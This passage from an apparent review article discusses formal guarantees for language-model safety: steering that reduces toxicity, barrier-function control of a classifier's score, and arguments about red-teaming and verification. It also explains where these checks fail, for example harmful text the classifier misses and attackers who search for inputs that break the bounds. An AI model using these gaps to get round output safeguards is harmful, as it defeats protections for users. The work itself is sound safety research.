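Linear control reduced toxicity by a factor of 17 to 43 on these models. These factors are uncertain, since a toxicity rate of 0.12% is only about six toxic continuations in 5,000. Knowledge test scores hardly changed, but perplexity rose, especially on the smallest model. In their own tests, Nguyen and colleagues reduced toxicity about eightfold on Gemma and Llama. These are good practical results, but the tracking bound doesn't guarantee them, because no theorem links the strength of a feature to the toxicity of the text.

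A barrier function makes the link part of the specification. Silvestre, Abella and Tabuada (2025), in *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, define $h$ as a toxicity limit minus the score that a classifier gives the text with its predicted next token. The text is acceptable while $h \ge 0$. If a controller can always ensure

$$\dot h \ge -a h$$

for some positive $a$, then $h$ can shrink toward zero but never become negative. In their model, the controller steers one extra token at the start of the prompt. This token affects the last one only through attention, so the proof needs a more complicated condition that involves the second derivative of $h$.

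Silvestre and colleagues prove that suitable steering exists for almost every choice of attention matrices, under a mild condition on how the classifier's score changes. The proof also requires a safe starting state and allows steering of any strength. It treats depth as continuous, but a real transformer has a finite number of layers, and its score could jump past the limit between two of them. They don't design or test a controller. Even a working controller would guarantee only a low classifier score, so the model could still produce harmful text that the classifier misses.

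### The case for and against formal guarantees

The last specification in the opening table, that a model never gives dangerous instructions, is the most directly related to safety but the hardest to state mathematically. Whether instructions are dangerous can depend on who receives them and what else that person knows. Several answers that are harmless individually may also be dangerous together. A proof about one next token or one forward pass would therefore not show that a model meets this specification, even if the proof covered every possible prompt.

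Supporters of formal guarantees argue that testing can't settle it either. Kezins and colleagues point out that red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, shows only that the attempted attacks failed. Gross and colleagues present formal proofs as one approach to making powerful AI systems safe, citing a 2024 framework for "guaranteed safe AI" by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and others. Gross and colleagues think proofs for large models will have to be compact, so they try to base them on an understanding of the model.

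One objection is that the properties people care about have no formal definition. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge this and define harm through examples. But their regions include only the kinds of harm in those examples, and a vector that fails the test can't be translated back into a prompt. Somani narrows the claim to a precise statement about a declared set of prompts, which can be checked. If a proposed explanation is wrong, the verification method produces an explicit counterexample. This is convincing for small components, but proofs about closing quotation marks don't combine into a proof about dangerous instructions.

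Another objection is that proofs don't scale. Kezins and colleagues argue that approximation errors accumulate across attention layers until the bounds are no longer informative, so they verify only the last step of the classifier. Somani addresses this by changing the model to make it easier to verify. In the GPT-2-sized model, replacing the heads raised perplexity only from 24.7 to 25.6, but the changes produced a proof for just one narrow task.

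Gross and colleagues suspect that the difficulty may be more basic, because even when a network's errors mostly cancel, there may often be no short explanation of why. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with heuristic guarantees for typical cases. If 100 errors are each −1 or 1, their sum can reach 100, but if they are independent it will rarely exceed 30. Such an estimate could be far tighter than a proven bound. It would be least reliable against an attacker, who searches for inputs on which the errors are not independent.
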